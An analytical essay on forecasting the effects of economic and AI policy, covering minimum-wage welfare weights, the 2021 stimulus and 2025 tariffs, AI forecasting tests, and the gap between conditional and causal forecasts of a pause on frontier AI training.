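In the 1950s, Milton Friedman thought that people disagreed about the minimum wage mainly because they predicted different effects, and that better evidence could end the disagreement. An essay from the Cato Institute calls him far too optimistic about what empirical studies would achieve. Even if people had agreed on the effects, they might still have disagreed about the policy.

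Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), a blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, accepts the estimates from Clemens's team and concludes that the California law was not a big win for workers. The Sling's *Was California's 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?* accepts the first job-loss estimate for the sake of argument and reaches the opposite conclusion. By its calculation, of every 1,000 workers, 27 lost a job and 973 gained $4 an hour, or about $7 million a year in total. Those 973 could have given $100,000 a year to each of the 27 and still come out ahead.

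That calculation overstates the gain, because average pay rose by about 8%, not by $4 an hour. An 8% raise on a $16 wage is $1.28 an hour, or $2.2 million a year for the 973 workers. That would not cover the awards. But the other 27 lost only about $0.8 million a year in pay, so workers as a group still gained.

Tabarrok's main objection is the cost to customers. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that restaurant prices rose by 3.3% to 3.6% relative to metropolitan areas elsewhere, although Reich's study estimated that food prices rose by only about 1.5%. Tabarrok expects poorer households to bear more of the cost because they spend a larger share of their budgets on fast food. The Sling replies that there is no objective way to weigh workers' gains against consumers' losses. It also disputes the price estimate,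 but a more accurate figure would not settle how to weigh those losses against the gains.

### A $15 federal minimum

The same problem arises on a national scale. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress without recommending policies, estimated the effects of three higher minimums by 2025 in *The Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage*. The figures used here are from the version corrected that November.

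| Effect in 2025 | $15 | $12 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost (median estimate) | 1.3 million | 0.3 million | almost none |
| Range with a two-thirds chance of being right | about 0 to 3.7 million | about 0 to 0.8 million | about 0 to 0.1 million |
| Workers lifted from below the new minimum | 17.0 million | 5.0 million | 1.5 million |
| Fall in the number of people in poverty | 1.3 million | 0.4 million | almost none |
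| Income of families below the poverty line | +$7.7 billion | +$2.3 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| Income of all families | −$8.8 billion | −$0.7 billion | about zero |

Total income falls because the economy produces slightly less. Families with incomes more than six times the poverty line bear most of the losses. Under the $15 option, they lose $28.4 billion through lower profits and higher prices.

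Two readers can accept every median estimate and still prefer different options. If one thinks it takes ten pay rises to make up for one lost job, she will prefer the $15 option, which scores 17.0 − 10 × 1.3 = 4.0, to the $12 option, which scores 5.0 − 10 × 0.3 = 2.0. If the other thinks it takes fifteen, he will prefer the $12 option, which then scores 0.5, to the $15 option, which scores −2.5.

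Their scores ignore how large the pay rises are and who gets them. Welfare weights can take account of both. If a dollar to a family below the poverty line counts *w* times as much as a dollar to anyone else, an option's value is

change in total income + (*w* − 1) × change in poor families' income.

| Weight on poor families' income (*w*) | $15 | $12 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$8.8 billion | −$0.7 billion | about zero |
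| 2 | −$1.1 billion | +$1.6 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| 3 | +$6.6 billion | +$3.9 billion | +$0.8 billion |

With equal weights, no option beats leaving the minimum wage alone. The best option is $12 with a weight of 2 and $15 with a weight of 3, and it changes from one to the other at a weight of 2.5.

The totals leave out some facts that matter for the choice. The 1.3 million is the number out of work in an average week. It could mean that 1.3 million people are out of work all year, or that four times as many are each out of work for three months. CBO's later online tool, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, describes both extremes and assigns workers spells of joblessness based on past patterns. Many people would find it much worse for a small group to lose a year of work than for a larger group to lose three months each. CBO also left out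 possible effects on health, schooling and crime.

The estimates have also changed. In 2021, CBO estimated that a $15 minimum would reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs and the number of people in poverty by only 0.9 million, according to American Action Forum's *Assessing CBO's Report on the Raise the Wage Act* (2021). A given minimum has less effect as ordinary wages rise, so the 2019 figures do not describe what a $15 minimum would do if Congress passed one now. A 2026 working paper by Neumark and Emma Wohl raises a more basic challenge. It concludes that higher minimum wages reduce low-income workers' overall income, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Minimum Wage Hurts Poor Workers, New Study Finds*. If that is right, the gain to poor families in CBO's table may not exist, and giving those families more weight would make the $15 option look worse.

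### Could an AI system know the right weights?

Some philosophers think value questions have right and wrong answers. Levine's *can AI solve "wicked problems"?* discusses this view and its rivals. One candidate for the right answer is utilitarianism, which holds that the best policy is whichever produces the most total welfare. If utilitarianism is true, a machine could in principle calculate which policy is best, perhaps with less bias than a person.

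Part of that calculation is empirical. Economists often assume that a 1% rise in income adds the same amount to anyone's welfare, so that a dollar matters less the more someone has. CBO's tool projects average incomes in 2029 of $12,300 for families below the poverty line and $285,900 for those with at least six times the poverty-line income. If a 1% rise is worth the same to everyone, a dollar adds about 23 times as much welfare in the first group as in the second, and the $15 option comes out well ahead on CBO's 2019 averages. A full calculation would also count the large losses of people who become jobless. An AI system might estimate all this better than any human economist.

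But data on income and happiness can't show that total welfare is the right goal. Someone may hold that taking away one person's job is worse than failing to raise another's pay, even if the raise would add more welfare than the job loss would remove. Levine also doubts that good moral reasoning follows a formula, because people often have to judge a school or a market as a whole rather than variable by variable.

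The opposing view is that the choice belongs to citizens, however much an AI knows. When Levine asked ChatGPT whether AI could resolve such problems, it answered that AI "cannot choose [values] in a legitimate way". This view doesn't depend on values being matters of taste. A minimum wage takes income from some people and gives it to others, and those who must live under the law can reasonably demand a say in it even if an expert knows the best answer. Levine adds that being a decision-maker is valuable in itself, and that people would lose this if they simply accepted a machine's verdict.

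Societies let institutions make decisions that involve values. Levine compares AI to science, law and markets, which also turn many people's contributions into answers that no individual chose. He thinks chatbots decline to settle value questions because their developers have so far told them to. Citizens could delegate some of these choices to an AI system, as they delegate others to courts, but delegating would still be their decision, and they would need a way to reverse it.

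A claim to know the right weights also cannot be tested. Economists can eventually compare a forecast of job losses with estimates of what happened, even if they argue about those estimates, but no later event will show that a poor family's dollar should have counted for 3 rather than 2. An AI system therefore cannot build up a record of being right about the weights. If its answers have a political slant, users could mistake that slant for moral knowledge. An adviser can avoid the problem by reporting that, on CBO's 2019 figures, a $15 minimum wage is better than a $12 one only for people who give poor families' income more than 2.5 times the weight of everyone else's.

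## The 2021 US stimulus and the 2025 tariffs: forecasting a whole economy

Studies of the minimum wage compare places that raised it with places that did not. When a policy affects a whole country at once, economists can't make that comparison, so they have to rely mostly on models of what the economy would have done without the policy. They published many forecasts for two recent American policies, the 2021 stimulus and the 2025 tariffs, and official statistics now show how accurate those forecasts were.

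### The 2021 stimulus

In March 2021 Congress passed the American Rescue Plan, a $1.9 trillion package that sent most adults $1,400 and extended unemployment benefits. It came less than three months after a $900 billion package. The table shows forecasts of inflation over the four quarters to the end of 2021. The forecasts use the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses for its 2% inflation target.

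| Forecast | PCE inflation in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve officials (median), December 2020 | 1.8% |
| CBO, February 2021 | 1.7% |
| Federal Reserve, March 2021 | 2.4% |
| Federal Reserve, June 2021 | 3.4% |
| Federal Reserve, September 2021 | 4.2% |
| Federal Reserve, December 2021 | 5.3% |
| Outcome, as first published | 5.5% |

The CBO's forecast left out the American Rescue Plan because the agency assumes that current law will continue. Fed officials could account for the plan, since they made their March forecasts a few days after it became law, but the highest forecast among them was 2.6% inflation. Private forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed in February expected about 2%. The Fed also misjudged how long the inflation would last. In December 2021 its median forecast for 2022 was 2.6%, but inflation again exceeded 5%.

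The best-known warning came from Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary. In February 2021 he compared the package with the *output gap*, the difference between what the economy was producing and what it could produce. The CBO estimated the gap at about $50 billion a month and shrinking, while the package would add about $150 billion a month. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), shared the worry and noted that households had also saved unusually large amounts during the pandemic.

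In March, Summers gave a one-in-three chance each to inflation taking off, a slowdown caused by the Fed raising interest rates sharply, and fast growth without inflation, so he did not claim to know that inflation would take off. Equal chances would have earned him no credit for discrimination on Tetlock's tests. But a one-in-three chance of high inflation was a much more useful warning than anything in the official forecasts, and it would have justified some insurance against high inflation.

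Growth was also a surprise. In March the Fed expected the economy to grow by 6.5% over 2021, but the first published figure was 5.5%. If strong demand had been the only surprise, growth should have beaten the forecast, as inflation did. The shortfall suggests that supply was tighter than the Fed had assumed.

### How much of the inflation came from the stimulus

In October 2021, while the plan was taking effect, San Francisco Fed researchers Barnichon, Oliveira and Shapiro estimated in *Is the American Rescue Plan Taking Us Back to the '60s?* that it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to core inflation, which excludes food and energy, through 2022. They based this on the past relationship between inflation and the number of job vacancies per unemployed person.

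Five months later, Jordà, Liu and colleagues at the same bank compared the United States with other rich countries in *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (2022). They estimated that government support had added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. This figure covers all pandemic support, not only the March 2021 plan, but the tenfold gap between the two estimates is hard to explain by that difference alone.

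Later studies estimated how much of the inflation came from demand and how much from supply. Shapiro's *How Much Do Supply and Demand Drive Inflation?* (2022) attributes a rise in the price of a good or service to demand when price and sales both rise unexpectedly, and to supply when the price rises while sales fall. It attributes about half of the extra inflation as of mid-2022 to supply and a third to demand, with the rest unclear. *Quantifying the Inflationary Impact of Fiscal Stimulus Under Supply Constraints* (2023), by Di Giovanni, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues, uses a model of many linked industries. It attributes about two thirds of the inflation to demand and at least half of that, or a third or more of the total, to government support.

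Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) concluded in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* that most of the initial surge in inflation came from energy prices, food prices and shortages of goods such as cars. Overheated labour markets, which critics of the stimulus had feared most, mattered little at first but had longer-lasting effects. Blanchard's later work suggests that his warning was right about inflation but largely wrong about how it would arise.

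Part of the disagreement is about how to classify the causes of inflation. If Americans spend their stimulus cheques on furniture and the ports clog up, the price rise looks like the result of a supply shortage, although the cheques helped to cause it. Taken together, the studies make it likely that government support added about two or three percentage points to inflation at its peak. They do not isolate the effect of the March 2021 plan or show that it was a mistake. Jordà and colleagues warn that without the support the economy might have slid into deflation and slower growth.

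### The 2025 tariffs

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country. A week later he suspended the highest of them for 90 days. The table compares four forecasts for 2025 with the CBO's later estimate of what happened. Every figure covers the four quarters to the end of the year.

| Source | Growth | PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, January 2025 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
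| JPMorgan, 4 April 2025 | −0.3% | – |
| Federal Reserve (median), June 2025 | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| CBO, September 2025 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| CBO's estimate of the outcome, January 2026 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The first row comes from CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025), which predates the tariffs, and the last from CBO (2026). Once the CBO took the tariffs into account, its inflation forecast improved, from 0.6 points too low to 0.3 too high, but its growth forecast got worse. When the September forecast came out, a White House spokesman said the president's policies would "prove the forecasters wrong", according to Fortune (2025). He was right about growth in 2025, but inflation did rise.

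There was no recession in 2025 either. In April, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* had, on average, put the chance of one within a year at 45%. That outcome alone cannot show that 45% was wrong, but it does count against JPMorgan's forecast that the economy would shrink.

The tariffs may have slowed growth even though both figures are 1.9%. Companies were spending heavily on AI data centres at the same time, so without the tariffs the economy might have beaten the January forecast. Treating that forecast as the counterfactual would repeat the mistake in the Camden hospital programme, where the counterfactual was the patients' past.

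### Scoring forecasts of a moving policy

The tariffs kept changing, which makes the forecasts hard to score. Down To Earth's *April 2 tariffs will reduce US economy size* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, expected the 2 April announcement alone to lower growth in 2025 by 0.5 percentage points. Later that month, the Budget Lab put the effect of all US trade policy at 1.1 points, based on an average tariff of 28%, according to Infometrics (2025). The average rose from about 3% at the start of 2025 to a peak of only about 16% in September, according to *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026).

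A fair test would use the effect the Budget Lab would have forecast for the tariffs that actually applied. If the effect is proportional to the rise in the average tariff rate, a rise of 13 points instead of 25 would reduce the forecast effect on growth from 1.1 points to about 0.6. This estimate is crude, and it is still too large for 2025 as a whole because the rate was below its peak for most of the year. An effect of half a point or less could easily go undetected among the other things that affected growth that year.

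Even the current tariff level is uncertain. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that rested on emergency powers, while others stayed in force (McClelland and Wong (2026), *TPC Tariff Tracker*). Rainey (2026), in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*, cites a Tax Foundation economist who counts more than 50 tariff changes in Trump's second term and puts the average rate at 12%, down from above 14% before the ruling. Krugman (2026), in *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*, gives an effective rate of about 7%. Much of the gap is probably because importers pay less than the legal rate. Amiti and colleagues found that they paid only about two thirds of it, because of exemptions, the timing of shipments and switching to suppliers with lower tariffs. In late November 2026 Trump announced plans for another round of tariffs.

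How accurate the CBO's forecasts look depends on whether changes in policy count as errors. Customs duties brought in $195 billion in fiscal year 2025, about $114 billion more than the CBO had projected that January, and by convention it counts the effects of policy changes such as the tariffs as forecasting errors. Its January 2025 projection of total revenue was 4% too low with customs duties included and 2% too low without them (CBO (2026)). Both errors are smaller than its average of 6%. The 2% figure is the better measure of how well the CBO understands the economy, but someone planning a budget needs the 4% figure.

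### When the price effect arrived

Judged by the same method, warnings that the tariffs would raise prices would have looked wrong at the end of 2025 and right seven months later. *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* (Mehrotra, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed analysis, compared how much prices had risen for different kinds of goods with how much their tariffs should have raised them. It found almost no relationship in December 2025 but a clear one by July 2026. Clothing and footwear prices, for example, were rising by 3.5% a year in July, up from 0.3% in December.

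Amiti and colleagues explain part of the delay. They estimate that a 10% tariff on all imports raises consumer goods prices by 2.6% within a year. Imported goods account for 1.7 points of this, and their prices rise quickly. The other 0.9 points take nine to twelve months and come from American producers, who raise their prices because they pay more for imported parts and face weaker foreign competition.

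Core PCE inflation was 3.3% in July 2026. In January the CBO expected it to ease, and its quarterly projections imply about 2.9% for the year to the third quarter. Mehrotra attributes 0.2 to 0.4 points of core inflation to tariffs and another 0.4 to computer equipment, which the AI investment boom has made scarce. By that estimate, core inflation without tariffs would still be about a point above the Fed's target. PYMNTS's *Boston Fed Economists Say Tariffs Not Main Cause of 2025 Inflation* (2026) reports that economists at the Boston Fed also concluded that tariffs alone could not explain why inflation stayed near 3% in 2025.

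The New York Fed's figure of 2.9 percentage points looks much larger, but it covers only goods. Almazora (2026) reports in *Tariffs added 2.9 percentage points to goods inflation, New York Fed finds* that goods prices would have fallen without the tariffs. Goods other than food and energy make up roughly a quarter of core spending, so a 2.9-point increase in their inflation would add about 0.7 points to core inflation, around twice the Minneapolis estimate. More than a year after the tariffs began, economists at different Federal Reserve banks agreed that the tariffs had raised prices but disagreed about how much.

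### The usual size of the errors

Neither episode was unusual. CBO (2023) used its past errors to estimate a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6% and 3.1% a year over the next five years. Its typical error is therefore about 1.25 points a year, even though ups and downs partly cancel out over five years. The Budget Lab expected the tariffs to leave the economy 0.6% smaller in the long run. Spread over five years, that is about 0.12 points a year, a tenth of the typical error. Nobody could tell from the growth figures whether a forecast of the tariffs' effect was right.

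The same is true of single years. For 2026, CBO estimated a two-thirds chance that inflation would be between 1.7% and 3.7%, and the same chance that unemployment would be between 3.9% and 5.4%. These ranges may well reflect the real uncertainty, but the inflation range is at least five times as wide as Mehrotra's estimate of how much tariffs add to core inflation.

The record on recessions is worse. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with actual growth. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 years it examines (counting each country separately), or 12%.

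| Average private forecast made in | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The forecasters' predictions in April of the year before were right about whether there would be a recession in 1,150 of the 1,306 years. Someone who never predicted a recession would have been right in 1,153. The IMF's own forecasts were almost identical to the private ones, so a government could not have done better by asking a different institution.

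This comparison is slightly unfair because it gives no credit to a forecaster who sees a 30% chance of recession, but who should still expect growth on average. But the April forecasts for years that turned out to be recessions were also very close to the forecasts for all years, so forecasters had hardly any idea which years would be bad. They then cut their forecasts in a series of small steps. If they had fully used new information, earlier cuts would not have predicted later ones. They missed booms in the same way.

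Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. In October 2022, while the Fed was raising interest rates quickly, a Bloomberg Economics model estimated a 100% chance of an American recession within a year. The economy kept growing, so the forecast got the worst possible Brier score.

### Why economies are hard to predict

Large economic shocks are rare and differ from one another. Before the pandemic, the United States had never sent out trillions of dollars while factories were closed by disease, and the 2025 tariffs were its highest in nearly a century. Vivalt's AI models could draw on hundreds of trials of cash transfers and job training, but there is only one case of a 16% average tariff in an economy with modern supply chains.

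Unlike weather forecasts, economic forecasts can also change the outcome they predict, because policymakers react to them. If warnings of a recession helped to persuade Trump to suspend his highest tariffs in April 2025, they made a recession less likely. The Fed raises interest rates partly because its staff predict inflation, and if the increase works, the prediction looks wrong.

The economist Robert Lucas described the third difficulty in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Forecasting models rely on past relationships, such as the one between unemployment and inflation. Lucas pointed out that these relationships depend on how people behave, which depends partly on the policy they expect. A government that changes the policy may therefore change the relationship it was relying on.

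Suppose that inflation follows the rule

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment rate).

Suppose people have expected 2% inflation for years, and in those years inflation was 2% when unemployment was 5% and 3% when unemployment was 3%. An economist who studies those years may advise the government to accept 3% inflation in return for low unemployment. But if inflation stays at 3%, people come to expect it, and workers and firms build it into wages and prices. Inflation is then 3% at 5% unemployment, so the advice fails even though the economist described the past correctly.

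Aleš Michl, the governor of the Czech National Bank, recalls that the bank's main model missed a change in how companies borrowed. When Czech interest rates rose far above those in the euro area, companies began to borrow in euros, which weakened the effect of the high rates. American importers similarly switched suppliers to avoid tariffs.

Forecasting is still possible despite the critique, because some responses to policy are small or slow and economists can estimate others. After 1976 they built models in which people form expectations about policy. The Czech model was one of these, but it missed the switch to euros because its designers had not included that option. An AI system that learns from historical data has the same weakness. It might do better if it can work out from people's incentives how they will respond to a new rule. Testing this would require policies unlike those in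 its training data.

### A wrong assumption found afterwards

Sometimes economists can trace their errors to a single number, such as the *fiscal multiplier*. This is how much a country's output changes when the government changes its spending or taxes by one dollar. With a multiplier of 0.5, a spending cut worth 3% of output shrinks the economy by 1.5%.

After the financial crisis of 2008 many European governments cut their deficits, and their economies did worse than forecast. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, examined the IMF's forecasts for 26 European countries. They fitted the equation

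growth − forecast growth = *a* + *b* × planned deficit cut.

The estimate of *b* was about −1.1, which means that for each 1% of output that a government planned to save, growth over 2010 and 2011 was about 1.1 points lower than forecast. If the forecasters had used the right multiplier, *b* would have been close to zero, because the size of the planned cuts would not have predicted their errors. The IMF's forecasters had apparently assumed a multiplier of around 0.5, so the true one was around 1.6, and a cut of 3% of output would have reduced output by nearly 5% instead of 1.5%.

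The countries that cut most also tended to have weak banks and heavy debts, which could have caused the disappointing growth. Blanchard and Leigh controlled for several such differences, and the result held. The most likely explanation is that the 0.5 figure came from ordinary times, when a central bank can offset spending cuts by lowering interest rates. In 2010, rates were already close to zero. The relationship weakened in later forecasts, perhaps because forecasters had learned from their mistake.

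Averaging the forecasts would not have helped, because other organisations made similar errors. An AI system trained on economics papers from before 2010 would probably have learned the same figure of 0.5. Blanchard and Leigh could detect the mistake only because 26 countries had tried versions of the same policy at once. They also stressed that their finding did not show that the cuts were wrong, since a government that might lose its lenders may have to accept a deep recession.

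### AI forecasts of growth and inflation

The most favourable result for AI comes from the Czech National Bank. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), a machine-learning model there predicted quarterly growth with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the bank's economists. The economists could use all of the bank's models and their own judgement. The model and the economists had the same data on the same day, and the bank has compared their forecasts in real time since 2023, so the model could not have seen the growth figures in advance.

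The model is a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of 1,000 simple models, each built on a random part of the data. It is not a language model and cannot explain a policy. It estimates growth in the current quarter from signs such as electricity use and lorry traffic, a task known as *nowcasting*. This is useful because official figures arrive late, but it does not help a minister predict what a tax cut will do next year. The contest has also covered only about fifteen quarters, too few to distinguish reliably between 0.22 and 0.21.

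The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* tested a language model on a harder task. OpenAI's o1 was told to forecast inflation a year ahead from each quarter between 2019 and 2024, using only information available at the time. Its typical error was 5.28 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 5.48 of the bank's main model. The comparison may have unfairly favored o1, because telling a model to ignore later events doesn't remove what it learned about them in training. Either way, errors of more than 5 points mean that both models largely missed the surge that took Czech inflation to 18% in 2022.

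### Fast growth that breaks

More capable AI models should make better forecasts, and they do on yes-or-no questions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports an important exception. Karger also helped build ForecastBench, whose yes-or-no questions provide the main evidence that AI has caught up with superforecasters.

The researchers showed as many as 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, the early part of a series of numbers and asked how it would continue. In one test the numbers were daily infections in 50 simulated epidemics, which grew faster and faster until a public-health measure brought them down. The models saw 60 days of growth, without being told what the numbers represented, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Each forecast consisted of five percentiles. The 90th, for example, is the number that the outcome should be below 90%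 of the time.

Merrill and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy with its score on a general index of AI capability. A positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Steady, straight-line growth with a similar drop | +0.61 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| The same, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
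| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |

The problem arose when growth sped up before a sudden drop. More capable models were better at spotting the acceleration, and they raised the top of their forecast range to follow it. Sudden drops alone did not cause the problem, since more capable models did better on the straight-line series.

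Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the trend had broken, so those results cannot show how often an ordinary user would run into the problem. The measles test is better evidence because it covers every usable season, 1,339 series in all. There was no such effect for influenza, which rose less steeply.

Under the scoring rule, a forecast with a high upper end can receive a large penalty. If *q* is the 90th percentile and *y* is the outcome, the penalty is 0.1 × (*q* − *y*) when the outcome is lower than *q* and 0.9 × (*y* − *q*) when it is higher. If one model sets its 90th percentile at 2,000 cases and another at 20,000, the second model's penalty is 1,800 larger for any outcome of 2,000 cases or fewer.

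| Outcome | Penalty with *q* = 2,000 | Penalty with *q* = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases | 100 | 1,900 |
| 5,000 cases | 2,700 | 1,500 |

The second model does better in a large outbreak. But if nine seasons in ten are ordinary, its average penalty is 1,860, compared with 360 for the first. A yes-or-no question would not reveal the difference. For example, both models might assign a 95% probability to more than 800 cases and earn the same excellent Brier score.

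Merrill and colleagues saw the same reversal in a computer strategy game, where models forecast quantities such as the size of a civilisation's treasury. More capable models did worse when the researchers scored their ranges in full (−0.51), but better when the researchers turned those same ranges into answers to a yes-or-no question (+0.50). Anyone choosing models by yes-or-no questions alone would therefore pick the ones with the worst ranges.

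The more capable models gave wider ranges, and outcomes fell below their 90th percentile more often, so they were not simply more overconfident. About 90% of outcomes should fall below that level, but for measles 16 weeks ahead, only 21% fell below the average model's 90th percentile, which was therefore usually too low. The capable models' poor scores seem to come largely from a minority of forecasts that were far too high. For Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's median forecast was about seven million times the outcome.

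Officials would normally tell a model what the numbers represent. In the tests, this helped in some cases but not all. When the prompt named the country and start date, the correlation for Covid-19 rose from −0.49 to +0.39, and the correlation for house prices also rose above zero. For measles and the simulated epidemics, it became less negative. For hyperinflation it did not change, even though models asked directly about those episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. In the forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its forecast still followed the trend.

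Most of these tests kept the models' reasoning at its lowest setting, which could have made capable models look worse than they are. Merrill and colleagues found that in the strategy game, where models used their default settings, the effect was at least as strong among the 11 that reasoned before answering, although with so few models this could be due to chance. When they reran three leading models on 300 measles series with extended reasoning, the models' long-range scores barely changed. They have not repeated the epidemic, housing or hyperinflation tests this way, and all the models are older than the best ones available in late 2026.

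## A pause on AI training: why predicting what follows is not predicting an effect

An official considering a policy can ask a forecaster for two kinds of forecast that sound almost the same. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome in cases where some condition turns out to hold. A *causal forecast* gives the probability of the outcome if someone brings that condition about and the background is otherwise unchanged. For example, rain is likely when most people on a street are carrying umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make rain more likely.

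In August 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, published an example that could badly mislead a legislator. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Tom Liptay imagined being a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a legal pause on training the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. He asked Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI disaster, defined as more than $1 billion of damage from an event caused mainly by AI. Its estimate was 62% if the United States legislated a pause before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not.

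These figures would mean that a pause makes a disaster almost eight times as likely if they were causal forecasts, but Opus 5 based them on what would lead to a pause. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance because the president and Congress were so unlikely to want one. It wrote that a world with a pause is "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock", and that the same shock would make heavy damage likely. Liptay considers this a well-reasoned conditional forecast and thinks the fault lies with the question.

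Some people need the 62% figure. An insurer that hears Congress has passed a pause should suspect that something has gone badly wrong and raise its prices. But a legislator deciding how to vote needs the causal forecast.

### The arithmetic

An invented model shows how a pause that reduces the risk could still produce Opus 5's figures. None of these numbers is an estimate of the real risk.

| | Shock (6% of futures) | No shock (94%) |
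|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 20% | 0.3% |
| Chance of disaster without a pause | 80% | 4% |
| Chance of disaster with a pause | 76% | 3% |

The pause lowers the risk in both columns. Now imagine 100,000 possible futures that follow these percentages.

| | Futures | Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Shock and pause | 1,200 | 912 |
| Shock, no pause | 4,800 | 3,840 |
| No shock, but a pause | 282 | 8 |
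| No shock, no pause | 93,718 | 3,749 |

Congress passes a pause in 1,482 of these futures, or 1.5%. A disaster occurs in 920 of those, or 62%. Among the 98,518 futures without a pause, a disaster occurs in 7,589, or 7.7%. The model reproduces all three of Opus 5's figures.

To get the causal forecast, we impose a pause in all 100,000 futures. Disasters then occur in 4,560 of the 6,000 futures with a shock (76%) and 2,820 of the 94,000 without one (3%), for a total of 7,380, or 7.4%. If nobody pauses in any of them, disasters occur in 4,800 futures with a shock and 3,760 without one, for a total of 8,560, or 8.6%. The pause lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points.

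The conditional and causal forecasts for a pause use the same two risks, 76% and 3%, but weight them differently:

conditional: 0.81 × 76% + 0.19 × 3% = 62%

causal: 0.06 × 76% + 0.94 × 3% = 7.4%

The 0.81 is the share of futures with a pause that also have a shock (1,200 out of 1,482). The 0.06 is the share of all futures that have a shock. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a policy helps in every group but looks harmful overall.

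Opus 5's figures are equally consistent with a pause that increases the risk. Suppose a pause makes the risk 75% after a shock and 6% without one, perhaps because training moves to countries with weaker safeguards. The conditional forecasts are still 62% and 8%, but imposing a pause now raises the risk from 8.6% to 10.1%. Someone who knows only the conditional forecasts therefore cannot tell whether a pause would raise or lower the risk.

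Events are unlikely to settle the matter. If Opus 5's political forecast is right, there is a 98.5% chance that no pause passes, and then nobody can check the 62% estimate. If Congress did pass a pause and a disaster followed, the estimate would look accurate, but nobody would know whether the pause had made the disaster more or less likely.

### Adding background variables

The obvious fix is to ask about the shock as well. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. A forecaster estimates the risk with and without a pause, first assuming a shock and then assuming none, and weights the estimates by how likely a shock is overall. Ten yes-or-no variables would make 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask people about, but an AI system could easily produce that many estimates. Alexander says at least one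 company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

The method depends on finding the right variables and measuring them well. Suppose the forecaster cannot observe shocks and instead uses newspaper reports of serious AI incidents, which capture only some of them. In the invented model, the adjusted forecasts would be as follows.

| Share of shocks the stand-in catches | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
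|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 7.7% |
| Half | 53% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 28% | 8.5% |
| All | 7.4% | 8.6% |

Even when the stand-in catches 90% of shocks, a pause still seems to triple the risk, because pauses without a shock are so rare. In 100,000 futures, the stand-in misses 600 shocks, and 120 of those lead to a pause. Only 282 pauses happen without a shock, so about 30% of the pauses where the stand-in shows no shock follow one it missed.

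Controlling for more variables can also make the estimate of the pause's effect worse. If the pause drives companies to train their models abroad, a forecaster who compares only futures with the same amount of foreign training will miss part of the pause's effect. To avoid this, the forecaster has to know which variables the policy affects and which ones influence the policy, which already requires a good deal of causal knowledge.

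FutureSearch has a related system that looks for factors shared by many of its forecasts and adjusts the forecasts to agree with one another. *The shared world model behind every forecast* reports that this improved the Brier scores of nine AI forecasters on past questions by 0.0003 to 0.0031. These were ordinary questions about events, so the gains are no evidence of causal skill. Making the forecasts consistent would not have helped with the pause, because the 62% and the 8% were already consistent.

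### Deciding by lot

People who design prediction markets have argued about this problem for years. The economist Robin Hanson proposed markets in which people bet on an outcome under each of two options. A decision maker could then choose the option with the better price, and bets on the other would be refunded. Hanson calls government guided by such markets "futarchy". The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objected in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that these markets share the problems of observational studies. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that the probability of A when people observe B means nothing for the chance of A if someone does B. That claim is too strong, because the two are sometimes equal.

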